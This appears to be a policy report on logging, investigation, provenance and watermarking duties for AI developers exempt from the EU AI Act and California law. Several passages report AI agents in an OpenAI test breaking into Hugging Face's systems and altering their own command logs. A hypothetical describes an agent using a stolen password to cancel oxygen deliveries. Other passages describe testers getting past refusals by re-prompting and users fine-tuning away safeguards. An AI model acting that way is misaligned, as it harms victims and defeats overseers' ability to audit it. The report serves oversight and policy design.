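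A duty to preserve logs costs nothing until an incident happens. If the company normally keeps its logs for 30 days, it would then have 60 gigabytes to save. Storing them for two years would cost €29, and four hours of work would cost €160. At the earlier example's 0.5% yearly chance of an incident, the expected cost is about €1 a year.

| Duty | Standing cost per year | Cost per incident |
|---|---|---|
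| Full logging, six months | €1,688 | Small |
| Outside-action logging, six months | €401 | Small |
| Preservation only | Nothing | €189 |

The figure for staff time is a guess, and it affects the total cost far more than the price of storage does. But careless design can make storage expensive too. If the software saves the whole conversation again at every step, the same tasks fill 9.3 terabytes and cost about €2,240 a year to store. A company handling a billion such tasks a year would pay about €120,000 for storage under full logging. That is still a heavy burden, though much less than the €1 million in the earlier example, which assumed a higher price per request.

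The cheapest duty, preserving existing logs, may produce no evidence. In the earlier example, a company's agent broke into an oxygen supplier's computers and cancelled 60 deliveries. Full logging would record the customer's instruction to clear a backlog, the old email containing the password, and the agent's reasoning. Logging only outside actions would show that the agent entered the supplier's system and cancelled the orders, but not why. A preservation duty would save these records only if the company had kept them, and it might encourage companies to keep less.

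The 2026 incidents suggest how long companies should keep outside-action logs. OpenAI took a week to connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, so a company that deleted its logs after seven days would have lost most of the evidence. Anthropic did not look for its April incident until July, so records kept for only 30 days would already have been deleted. Keeping logs for six months would have preserved the evidence in both cases.

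### Why a victim's logs are not enough

Hugging Face had good records of the attack, covering more than 17,000 events, and used AI tools to reconstruct the timeline in hours instead of days. It could work out how the intruder got in and which credentials were at risk, but not whose model was responsible, or even whether the attacker was using a commercial service or an open-weight model. The attacker sent commands from many short-lived machines and coordinated them through public services.

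According to Cameron, Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, suspected a leading laboratory because the attack was so sophisticated. OpenAI confirmed his suspicion five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Cameron explains that such a delay matters because a victim may have to decide whether to notify regulators, customers and insurers before it knows whether it faces a criminal gang, a foreign government or a laboratory's runaway test.

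Outside-action logs could shorten the delay. An authority could send every developer on its register the addresses of the affected computers and the times of the incident, and each developer could search its own log for a match. The method works only if someone runs the search, and it would not identify criminals, because they would not keep or share such logs.

The agent must not be able to alter its own log. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents in OpenAI's test found ways to make a record show a different command from the one they had run. By 13 July the agents had not found a way to change older entries. Still, a log written inside the agent's own workspace is weak evidence. A developer could instead record traffic at a gateway that the agent cannot control. This suits logging outside actions, because the gateway captures what actually leaves the company's network.

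### Privacy

The main argument against keeping logs is that they contain other people's confidential information. Customers paste medical records, contracts and passwords into prompts, and agents read whole mailboxes. A six-month archive of this material would be an attractive target for thieves.

EU data protection law requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Article 2(7) of the AI Act, as amended in 2026, leaves that law and the rules on confidential communications intact, apart from limited exceptions such as checking systems for bias, according to the Future of Life Institute text.

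Exempt companies that keep logs are in a weaker legal position than regulated ones. A company that must keep logs by law can cite that duty as its legal basis, and customers cannot make it delete data that the duty covers. An exempt company that keeps the same logs voluntarily has to justify them by its own interests, and customers can challenge that justification. A narrow duty to keep logs, applied despite the exemption, would therefore give cautious companies some legal protection.

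The logging duty should cover as little personal data as possible. An outside-action log can record that an agent cancelled order 4471 without naming the patient, and that it used a certain account without storing the password. Full logging cannot avoid personal data this way, and this is a better reason than cost not to require it of every exempt developer. A preservation duty covers more sensitive material, but it applies only to companies that have had an incident, and only until the authority lifts it. Lawmakers could make the preservation duty expire after 90 days unless the authority extends it.

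### Requests, inspections and orders to keep data

The AI Office has powers concerning general-purpose models, and the 2026 amendments gave it further powers concerning certain systems built on them.

The European Commission's *Article 91* allows the Commission to ask a model provider for its technical documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. The provider must answer by the deadline, and the Commission can fine it for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* allows the AI Office to test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

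*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure it runs on in order to test it, including everything the provider's own employees can see. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing.

Article 75a gives the AI Office stronger tools for investigating AI systems. It mainly covers products whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as a chatbot sold by the company that trained it. Exceptions include critical infrastructure and products covered by other EU safety laws. The office can send a simple request, which the company may ignore, although any answer must be correct. It can also issue a binding decision. A company that defies the decision faces a fine and a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average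 daily income or turnover, which is up to €500 a day for a company with €3.65 million in annual turnover.

Article 75a also lets the office inspect premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, though national law may require a court's permission for an inspection. The office can order a company to retain data, which is the most useful of these powers for accident investigations. Articles 91 and 92 contain no equivalent order for models, so they give the office no express power to stop a provider from deleting its test records while the office drafts its questions.

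| Exempt developer | Must it answer questions? | Can the AI Office order it to keep data? |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher of an open-source model, or of one below 10^25 operations | Yes, under Article 91 | No express power |
| Company selling a low-risk product built on its own model | Yes, if the office issues a decision | Yes, to check the few duties that apply |
| Provider that judged its system not high-risk | Yes, including its written assessment | Only if it also built the model |
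| Developer testing an unreleased model | Disputed | Disputed |
| Purely scientific or military developer | No | No |

The powers are all limited by their purpose, which is to check compliance with the Act. If an exemption removes a duty, there is less to investigate. Article 75a covers the company with the delivery agents because it built its own model. But scheduling software is not high-risk, and the Act contains few rules the company could have broken. The AI Office would struggle to justify ordering it to keep the logs of the oxygen incident, because an order must concern data needed to assess compliance. An incident should therefore trigger a residual duty to cooperate, whether or not anyone suspects a breach of the law.

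Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office could only engage with providers informally until 2 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", although Article 91 does not distinguish simple requests from binding ones. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

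According to Constantin, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Stanciuc reports that the two companies were also asked whether the break-ins had affected any organisations in the EU. Both are large companies with legal departments, but a small open-source publisher abroad, which needs no EU representative, could ignore such a request.

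### Powers that no AI exemption removes

Some authorities can investigate a developer without relying on AI law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices, whatever technology a company uses. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to the CBS News report *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Axios reported.

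These powers have no compute threshold, so a company too small for California's law can receive the same demand. But the FTC's authority generally excludes true non-profits, so it may not cover a university laboratory or a charity that publishes model weights. The agency also needs a possible violation to investigate, and an accident may not involve one.

European data protection authorities can also demand information and enter premises when an incident involves personal data. In the United States, a company that expects a lawsuit must already preserve relevant evidence, and courts can penalise it for destroying records. A preservation duty would therefore add little work for an American developer that has clearly harmed someone. It would add more when the victim does not yet know who was responsible and so has not threatened to sue, as in the Hugging Face attack.

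### Investigating causes instead of blame

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aircraft accidents, and some other transport accidents, to find out why they happened, whereas regulators usually investigate to find out who broke a rule. The NTSB cannot fine anyone or write regulations, but it publishes recommendations.

The board relies on what it calls the party system. It invites organisations with useful knowledge, such as the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, to send technical staff. These staff help collect and check the facts under the board's direction. Lawyers and insurers cannot take part. Parties may propose conclusions, but the board decides the probable cause.

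After an accident, an aircraft operator must preserve the wreckage and records until the board takes custody of or releases them. This rule is a close precedent for the preservation duty. Nobody can use the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so companies have less reason to fight over its wording.

As in the party system, company staff helped outsiders with technical questions during METR's work at OpenAI, but OpenAI set the conditions. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and could describe the terms of their access. OpenAI gave them more than 1,000 unredacted records, and they called the exercise an excellent precedent.

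| | METR at OpenAI | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to investigate | OpenAI's invitation | Set by law and by the board |
| Scope | 26 June to 13 July; excluded OpenAI's own inquiry and planned fixes | The board decides |
| Evidence | What OpenAI agreed to share | The board can inspect and subpoena |
| Time | Six days on site | Often a year or more |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove non-public information | The board decides, within legal limits |
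| Use in damages suits | No special protection | The law bars use of the board's report |

Because the investigation's scope excluded earlier incidents from training, the investigators could not trace the behaviour back to the training that may have produced it. METR has since called for investigations into such root causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that investigators would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower initial investigations to establish basic facts sooner.

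A reader commenting on the online copy of the report by Wijk and colleagues objected that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has, imposed by law if necessary. The criticism is harsh, since OpenAI had no obligation to let anyone in. The argument for a legal duty is that, without one, the next company can refuse access.

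Under a legal duty to cooperate, investigators would choose the dates to examine and could request training records and question other firms. Cameron notes that three organisations controlled parts of the boundary that failed: OpenAI, Hugging Face and the supplier of OpenAI's package software. Any one of them might be exempt from AI law and still hold evidence that investigators need.

Besides legal access, an investigating body would need tools to read the logs and staff who understand AI training. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the material, so the company had to use an open-weight model on its own computers. An investigating body should arrange access to a suitable model in advance.

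For an exempt developer, cooperation could mean answering factual questions, handing over preserved records and letting investigators run the version of the system involved. If this took two employees one week, it would cost €3,200. At a 0.5% chance of an incident per year, the expected annual cost is €16, or less if the authority investigated only a few reported incidents. This is far cheaper than any standing duty to produce documents.

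### Trade secrets

A company may fear that investigators will leak its prompts, training methods or weights. A small developer's most valuable asset may be the prompts it wrote for its agent.

European Commission rules already offer some protection for companies' information. Outside experts must keep what they learn confidential and follow security protocols. When a provider accused by the Commission asks to see the evidence, normally only named outside lawyers and experts can read other companies' unredacted documents. The Commission must also consider an expert's contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, which could count against evaluators who work regularly with the laboratories. For systems under Article 75a, the AI Office can use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act.

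When the NTSB publishes its findings, it releases transcripts of the relevant parts of cockpit conversations but not the recordings. An agency investigating an AI incident could likewise explain that an agent had found a password in an old email without reproducing the email or the company's instructions. It should also examine the most sensitive material, especially model weights, on the company's premises to avoid creating another copy that could be stolen.

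### Self-incrimination

Investigators may also ask for information that exposes someone to prosecution. Cameron notes that a person who deliberately carried out the same break-ins as OpenAI's agents would probably face charges under US computer crime law. It is harder to say whether anyone is guilty when the software chose the method. An engineer who configured the test would have good reason to consult a lawyer before talking to an investigator.

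Companies have little protection against having to produce documents. In the United States, the constitutional right not to incriminate oneself belongs to individuals, and the Supreme Court held in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) that an employee who holds a company's records cannot refuse to produce them on that ground. In the EU, the Court of Justice decided in *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, that the Commission can require a company to supply facts and existing documents but cannot force it to admit an infringement.

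A residual duty fits within these limits if it covers logs, settings and dates without requiring the company to say whether it broke the law. Individuals need more protection, because a volunteer who runs an agent under her own name may be able to refuse to hand over records that would incriminate her. Lawmakers could bar prosecutors from using her answers against her, except where she lied. Without such a rule, the volunteers who know most about an accident would have the most reason to stay silent.

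## Provenance records for models and their outputs

Logs can show what an AI system did, but not where it came from. In the oxygen example, the authority would also want to know which other companies were running agents on the same downloaded weights, but nobody keeps such a list. Provenance records document the origins of models and their outputs. A training record describes the data a developer used to build a model, a lineage record names any older model that the developer adapted, and a content mark identifies the system that produced a particular image, recording or text. EU law requires training records and content marks even from many open-source developers, but it seldom requires anyone to record lineage.

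### What went into the model

Providers of general-purpose models that qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. According to the Act's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 104* page, this is because what providers must publish to qualify does not necessarily reveal what data they used or how they complied with copyright law. The exemption therefore lifts only the duties that openness largely fulfils.

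The copyright policy mainly concerns opt-outs. EU law generally lets developers copy works they can lawfully access for data mining, unless the owner has reserved the right, as a photographer might with a machine-readable notice on her website. The provider's policy must explain how it finds and respects such notices, because nobody can work this out from the weights.

The training summary follows a six-page template that the Commission published in July 2025. The provider first identifies itself, the model and the types of data used. It then describes its sources under six headings: public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, users' data, synthetic data and anything else. Finally, it explains how it respected data-mining opt-outs and removed illegal content. A provider that scraped the web must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Small firms need list only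 the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for published summaries in January 2026. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, although several of these companies had released new models since the duty to publish began in August 2025. The Commission could not yet fine companies for failing to publish. The researchers found four summaries from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, and scored all five against 242 criteria for transparency (whether the information is clear and complete) and usefulness (whether people can find and act on it).

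| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

In its document, Microsoft answered a question about training on public data by saying that it obeys privacy law. The document was not labelled as a summary under the Act, so Microsoft may not have intended it as one. The best score went to a public research project that covered four models in a single document, which suggests that the duty is manageable without a large legal department.

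The scores are based on the documents alone, without inspection of the training data, so a provider that left out an embarrassing source could still score well. A provider also scores well on a heading if it states that it used no data of that kind. Bria had little to disclose in its summary because it trained only on licensed material.

Training summaries mainly help people enforce copyright and privacy rights, but they are also useful for safety. In 2023, Stanford researchers found links to child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train popular image generators. After such a discovery, an authority could search the summaries to find every model trained on the dataset. The summaries would help much less with the oxygen incident, since a list of websites does not show why an agent used a stolen password.

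### Which model it came from

Most people who publish models start from somebody else's. They may train it further on their own data (fine-tuning), compress it or merge it with another model. A flaw in the original can pass to all the models derived from it.

The simplest lineage record is a declaration that names the parent model. Hugging Face, for example, lets publishers enter one on a model's description page, or "card". EU training summaries can also name the parent, and SpeakLeash's summary describes Bielik as a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model. But under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes a provider only by using more than a third of the original training compute. A person who adds 10^22 operations to a model trained with 3 × 10^24 has used one three-hundredth, so they don't have to publish anything about the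 new version.

A declaration can be vague about which file it covers, and including the file's hash solves that problem. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one of a model's parameters produces a different code. At 500 megabytes per second, hashing a 20-gigabyte model takes 40 seconds. Two people with matching hashes almost certainly have the same model. But a fine-tuned copy has a new hash, which can't be used to identify the model it was made from.

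Signing adds the publisher's identity. The publisher uses a secret key to sign the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file is the one the publisher signed. This protects users against a tampered copy, but a malicious publisher can still sign a dangerous model.

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components. For an AI product, it could include the model's name and hash, the parent model, the datasets and the software libraries. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to draw up such a list for their software, covering at least its direct dependencies, but they will not have to publish it. A company that already keeps such a list could add its AI models in minutes, whereas a volunteer would have to learn a new format for little benefit over a one-line declaration.

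### Testing whether one model derives from another

All of these records depend on the publisher's honesty. A company that has broken a model's licence, or wants to hide its use of a recalled model, will not name the parent. Statistical tests can sometimes find the connection anyway.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to test whether one model derives from another that requires only the ability to send prompts to both. The tester asks them to continue the same texts and counts how often they choose the same next word or word fragment. Unrelated models also agree fairly often, because many texts have an obvious continuation, so the tester measures how often the suspected derivative agrees with several unrelated models as well. If it agrees with the supposed parent significantly more than with any of the others, the tester concludes that it derives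 from that parent.

Suppose a suspect model matches its supposed parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and matches the closest unrelated model on 400. The standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points, so the 22-point gap is about ten standard errors and could hardly be chance. If the suspect had matched the parent on only 420 prompts, the two-point gap would be less than one standard error. The tester would need about 5,000 prompts for a gap of that size to reach two standard errors.

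Using more prompts reduces the chance of missing a real descendant. To avoid false accusations, the tester can require stronger evidence, which matters most when there are many possible parents. Testing 100 unrelated models at the usual 5% significance level would produce about five false matches.

Neither adjustment helps if the method's main assumption is wrong. Heavy modification can make a descendant behave unlike its parent, and models that different teams built independently can behave alike. Training on similar data might cause that similarity, as might distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

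The test achieved a precision of 90–95% and a recall of 80–90% on more than 600 models, so 5–10% of the models it identified as descendants were not, and it missed 10–20% of the real descendants. The largest models tested had about four billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models.

Precision would probably be lower if an authority searched a large collection for a few descendants. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models derive from a flawed one, and the test finds 85% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 17 real descendants and about ten unrelated models, a precision of 63%. That would justify asking a developer for its training records, but not fining it.

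### How much documentation publishers provide

*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) is the largest study so far of how publishers respond to the AI Act. It covers every public Hugging Face repository created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. The researchers searched more than 4.2 million cards, about a million discussions and more than 70 million records of changes for references to the Act. Two people independently classified the matches and agreed on 96% of them.

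After removing false matches, many from a language whose code is "aia", the researchers had 1,394 cards (about one in 3,000), 41 discussions and 132 records of changes. Most of the cards (1,129) contained a short statement that the publisher complied or that somebody else was responsible for compliance. Only nine claimed that the Act, or part of it, did not apply.

In one of the nine, the publisher made a flawed exemption claim, declaring that its model was not a general-purpose model because it had used fewer than 10^23 operations. That threshold comes from the Commission's guidelines, not the Act, and a model below it can still be part of a high-risk system or one that must mark its output. In a few others, users complained in discussions that a missing licence would cause problems under the Act. However, one user, whom others reported for spam, had opened ten of the 15 discussions about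 alleged violations.

Most of the three million models on the site are probably small or specialised enough to have no documentation duties under the Act, and publishers may comply without mentioning it, so the study does not show that thousands of publishers are breaking the law. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues acknowledge that not mentioning the Act does not prove non-compliance, but suspect that some publishers wrongly assume that uploading a model to Hugging Face is enough to qualify for the open-source exemption. They cite an earlier study in which only 37.8% of models declared a machine-readable licence. Without a licence, a publisher cannot show that it meets the exemption's conditions.

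Only 66.4% of models had even a card, which leaves about a million without one, and the researchers did not check whether the existing cards contained anything useful. But 99.5% of the demonstration apps on the same site had a card, because an app won't run without one. That difference is the best evidence that a lineage declaration could work. If publishers had to name a parent model, or state that there was none, before an upload could finish, nearly all of them would do it.

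### Marking AI-generated content

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated images, audio, video and text, as far as marking is technically feasible. It doesn't cover tools that only help with standard editing. New systems have had to comply since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market since 2 December, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Content already in circulation in August does not need a mark.

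The marking duty also covers open-source systems, as the law firm William Fry confirms in its summary of the Commission's guidelines, but it does not cover models. A developer who publishes only an image model's weights may therefore not have to mark anything, although the guidelines encourage such developers to build marking into the model. Whoever turns the weights into an app for others must add the marks. If someone runs the weights at home with their own code, there may be no provider to add marks.

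Providers can mark AI-generated content with metadata or a watermark. Metadata is stored in the same file as the content and can include details such as the generator's name and the date. An invisible watermark is a pattern in the pixels or sound itself. The EU's voluntary code of practice on marking generally asks providers to use several layers of marking, so that one may survive if another is lost. If the Commission finds the code inadequate, the 2026 amendments allow it to impose common rules instead.

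*SB 1000* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on the same subject, describes watermarking as a technology in its infancy and warns that screenshots, compression and image editors can all strip watermarks relatively easily. This is probably too pessimistic about newer watermarks, which developers design to survive such changes, but few would withstand a determined attempt at removal.

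| What happens to an image | Metadata | Invisible watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Someone takes a screenshot | Lost, because the screenshot is a new file | May survive |
| A website compresses it | Often lost | May survive or weaken |
| Someone tries to remove the mark | Easily removed | Often removable with the right tools |
| A user of open weights turns marking off | Never added | Never added |

The main problem for open releases is that users can remove the watermark. The published code for Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, added its watermark in a separate step, which users could skip by disabling one line. Building the watermark into the weights makes removal harder, but a user who has the weights can train the model further until the watermark disappears.

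People can also fake marks. The committee's analysis describes feeding a real photograph into a generator that returns it unchanged except for an added watermark. A politician could use this trick to discredit a genuine picture. A missing mark doesn't show that an image is real either, since people who want to deceive have the most reason to remove it. Marks on text are even less reliable, and California's law does not require them.

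### California's rules for generators and hosts

California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, originally applied only to generators with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000, which took effect on 30 September, removed that threshold, so the Act now covers anyone who produces a generative system publicly accessible in the state. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that providers must embed hidden marks in images, video and audio as far as technically feasible. Each mark must identify the provider, the system and its version, the time of creation and the individual item. Providers must also give the public a free tool for checking the marks, but they can now use someone else's, which greatly reduces the cost for small developers.

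Until 2029, SB 1000 also exempts systems that mainly serve as assistive technology, such as synthetic voices for people who cannot speak. A provider that falsely claims this exemption faces a $50,000 penalty.

The duty on websites that host models may have a larger effect. Under AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), a site that offers a generative system's code or weights for download must not knowingly offer a system that doesn't place the required marks. This duty starts on 1 January 2027, and each violation can cost $5,000. The rule has no size threshold, so it could cover a university's download page as well as Hugging Face.

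A post on The Build, written shortly before SB 1000 passed, points out that removing the user threshold also widens the hosting rule. The rule previously covered weights from perhaps a dozen large companies, but it could now cover a hobbyist's modified image model, because the hobbyist is also a provider. The post predicts that hosts will respond by filtering uploads, blocking Californians or requiring publishers to vouch for their models.

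The law also requires marks to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, which the post argues is impossible if users have the weights. Either the words "technically feasible" excuse open-weight developers from most of this duty, or nobody can lawfully publish such weights in California. The first reading is more plausible, because a legislature that wanted to ban open image models would probably have said so. But a cautious host may refuse to carry these models before a court confirms that reading.

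SB 1000 handles modified copies better. Once a provider knows that an identifiable licensee has disabled the marks, it has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee, who then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. If the licensee does neither or fails to report back, the provider must tell the attorney general. Notification suits open-source licences, which developers usually cannot revoke. The provider doesn't have to look for violations, so a volunteer isn't responsible for copies she knows nothing about.

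From January 2027, large online platforms, such as social networks with more than two million monthly users, must also detect standard provenance data, show it to users and not knowingly strip it, as far as is technically feasible. This could prevent many accidental losses of metadata.

### Choosing records for exempt developers

A parent-model declaration with a hash is the best candidate for a minimum legal requirement. If it takes ten minutes, it costs about €7 per release at the Commission's rate of €40 an hour. A hobbyist who publishes 20 models a year would spend about €130, or less if a website calculated the hashes and saved the parent model's details. The declaration should also name any model whose outputs the developer used for training, since distillation can pass on flaws without copying weights. The EU's training summary already covers this under synthetic data, but Hugging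 Face's summary for SmolLM3 left out one of the fields and put the answer in another.

A training summary takes longer. Ten hours would cost €400, which is reasonable for the developer of a general-purpose model but excessive for a student who adapts one with a few hundred examples. She could describe her own data in a sentence and link to the original model's summary.

Marking content makes sense for exempt companies that run a generator on their own servers, because they control what it produces and can use free tools. Lawmakers could require publishers of open-weight generators to switch marking on by default in any code they release, but should not hold the publishers liable when someone else switches it off. Authorities should not treat unmarked content as authentic.

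Even a complete set of parent declarations would not have identified everyone exposed in the oxygen incident. The authority could find published models that descend from the faulty one, but a company that runs the original weights inside its own product publishes no new model and so makes no declaration. Each exempt company should therefore record the name, version and hash of the model behind its product, and give that record to the authority on request. Making these records public would be riskier, because attackers who know how to defeat one model's safeguards could look up every product that uses it.

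## Open-weight models: who can carry which duty

An exempt company can record which model its product runs on, but the developer who published that model usually doesn't know the company exists. Once the weights are public, nobody controls the whole chain from training to use, so lawmakers have to decide who along that chain should report, keep logs and answer questions.

### What publishing the weights changes

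A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban a customer, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. People can copy the files and run them on computers that nobody else can monitor.

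Withdrawing a published model only stops new downloads from the developer. In a Hugging Face discussion found by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, the publisher of the image generator Stable Diffusion said it had retired versions 2.0 and 2.1, partly to prepare for the AI Act. Anyone who had already saved a copy could keep using it.

Safeguards rarely last either. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got round this by asking a few more times. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model on their own data, and that standard tests often miss the change.

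Licences don't restore the lost control. Meta prohibited military use of its Llama models, and people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes anyway.

A developer that publishes a model's weights may also sell access to the model on its own servers. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, does both. It can log and block misuse of its service like any other provider, so publishing the weights should not excuse it from duties concerning that service.

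### Who can do what

The table covers four actors. The original developer trains the model and publishes the weights. The hosting platform, such as Hugging Face, stores them for download. The modifier changes the model and publishes the result. The deployer runs the model in its own work or in a product it sells, although the AI Act would call the seller a provider.

| Duty | Original developer | Hosting platform | Modifier | Deployer |
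|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous abilities | Yes, before release | Partly: can scan files for hidden code | Partly: if it has the skill and money | Partly: for its own use |
| Declare an exemption | Yes | Partly: can ask publishers to do so | Yes | Yes |
| Report incidents | Partly: those it hears about | Partly: those it hears about | Partly: those it hears about | Yes |
| Log what the model does | No | No: sees only downloads | No | Yes |
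| Answer investigators' questions | Yes, about training | Yes, about uploads | Yes, about its changes | Yes, about use |
| Record lineage | Yes | Partly: can require and store it | Yes | Yes, for models it runs |
| Mark generated content | Partly: can switch marking on by default | Partly: can refuse generators without it | Partly: can leave it on | Yes |
| Withdraw or repair the model | Partly: for future downloads | Partly: its own copy | Partly: its own version | Yes: can stop using it |

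Deployers can perform more of these duties than anyone else, but they know the least about how the model was made. Some already run their own tests. *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes agencies evaluating such models on secure infrastructure and warns that running a model locally does not remove the need for testing and access controls.

The incident-reporting cell for the original developer is hard to fill in. Suppose a bank's security team finds a copy of a small developer's model on a server that criminals used to attack the bank, and emails the developer. The developer can't see or stop the criminals, but it can compare the file's hash with that of its own release to learn whether someone modified the model, then forward the email and the result to the authority. The authority would investigate, as it would for other exempt developers.

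If the authority asks the hosting platform to remove the model, the platform can delete its copy within minutes and block anyone from uploading the identical file again. But copies that people have already downloaded will remain, and changing a single parameter is enough to get past a block based on the file's hash. Other sites may also offer the model. *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* (Cerqueira Da Costa, 2026) notes that Meta declined to release some of its Llama 4 models in the EU, but that Europeans could easily get them through Ollama, a service for downloading and running models.

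Removing a model still makes sense if its files contain hidden malicious code, or if someone built it to produce child sexual abuse images. Removing a general-purpose model achieves much less and takes a tool away from legitimate users. Platforms should not have to remove models whenever somebody complains, since some complaints are spam. A better rule would require removal only on an authority's order, and would require the platform to keep a private copy, the uploader's contact details and a list of the versions that others have published, because removal could otherwise destroy evidence.

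The third hard case is a hobbyist, such as a student who fine-tunes a model on 300 recipes. She can name the parent model and describe her data, but she can't test whether the new version is better at hacking, and she may have weakened its safeguards without knowing it. A duty to test would stop her from publishing. Somebody who deliberately strips out a model's refusals and advertises the result as "uncensored", by contrast, knows what he has changed. The lineage declaration could include a yes-or-no question, which both would answer, about whether they set out to remove safeguards. Some people would lie, but many who publish uncensored models are proud of them and would probably answer truthfully.

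Publishers now often decide these questions in their own favour. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found model cards that make users responsible for complying with the AI Act, and others that point back to the developer of the original model. If a law assigned each duty to whoever can perform it, publishers could not use a model card to pass that duty to someone else.

### The argument for exemption

Open weights have benefits that hosted services can't match. AISI notes that users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model, and rely on a version the developer can't change or retire. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, needs access to the weights.

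Open-weight models also give customers an alternative to a few large suppliers. According to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), US export controls briefly took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline worldwide in June 2026, which showed European companies that a foreign supplier could cut them off overnight. The article also reports that the company Lindy reduced the cost of running its AI by about 95% when it switched from Claude to DeepSeek. Broader economic evidence is thin. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of advanced open-weight models, and they infer the likely benefits from research on open-source software.

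Outsiders can also inspect an open model without asking permission. AISI tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, without using Z.ai's servers. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also evaluated it and concluded that it was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models. Inspection has limits, since nobody can determine a model's behaviour by reading its parameters. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, warns that they may differ from other models in ways that ordinary evaluations miss.

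The last argument is that a model adds less harm by helping criminals write malicious code if they could get the same help elsewhere. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, used this test of "marginal risk" and found too little evidence to justify restricting open-weight models. It recommended that the government monitor them instead.

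### What has changed since 2024

When the agency reported, open models were well behind closed ones. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that put the gap at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The gap is now shorter, though its length depends on what researchers measure.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models by taking an open model's score on a general index and finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day afterwards. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the group's estimates, including a separate one for hacking.

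| Measurement | Leading open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| Raschka, general ability, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (United States) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, general ability, January to May 2026 | Average of leading models | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6–7 months |
| AISI, hacking, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (China) | 4–7 months |

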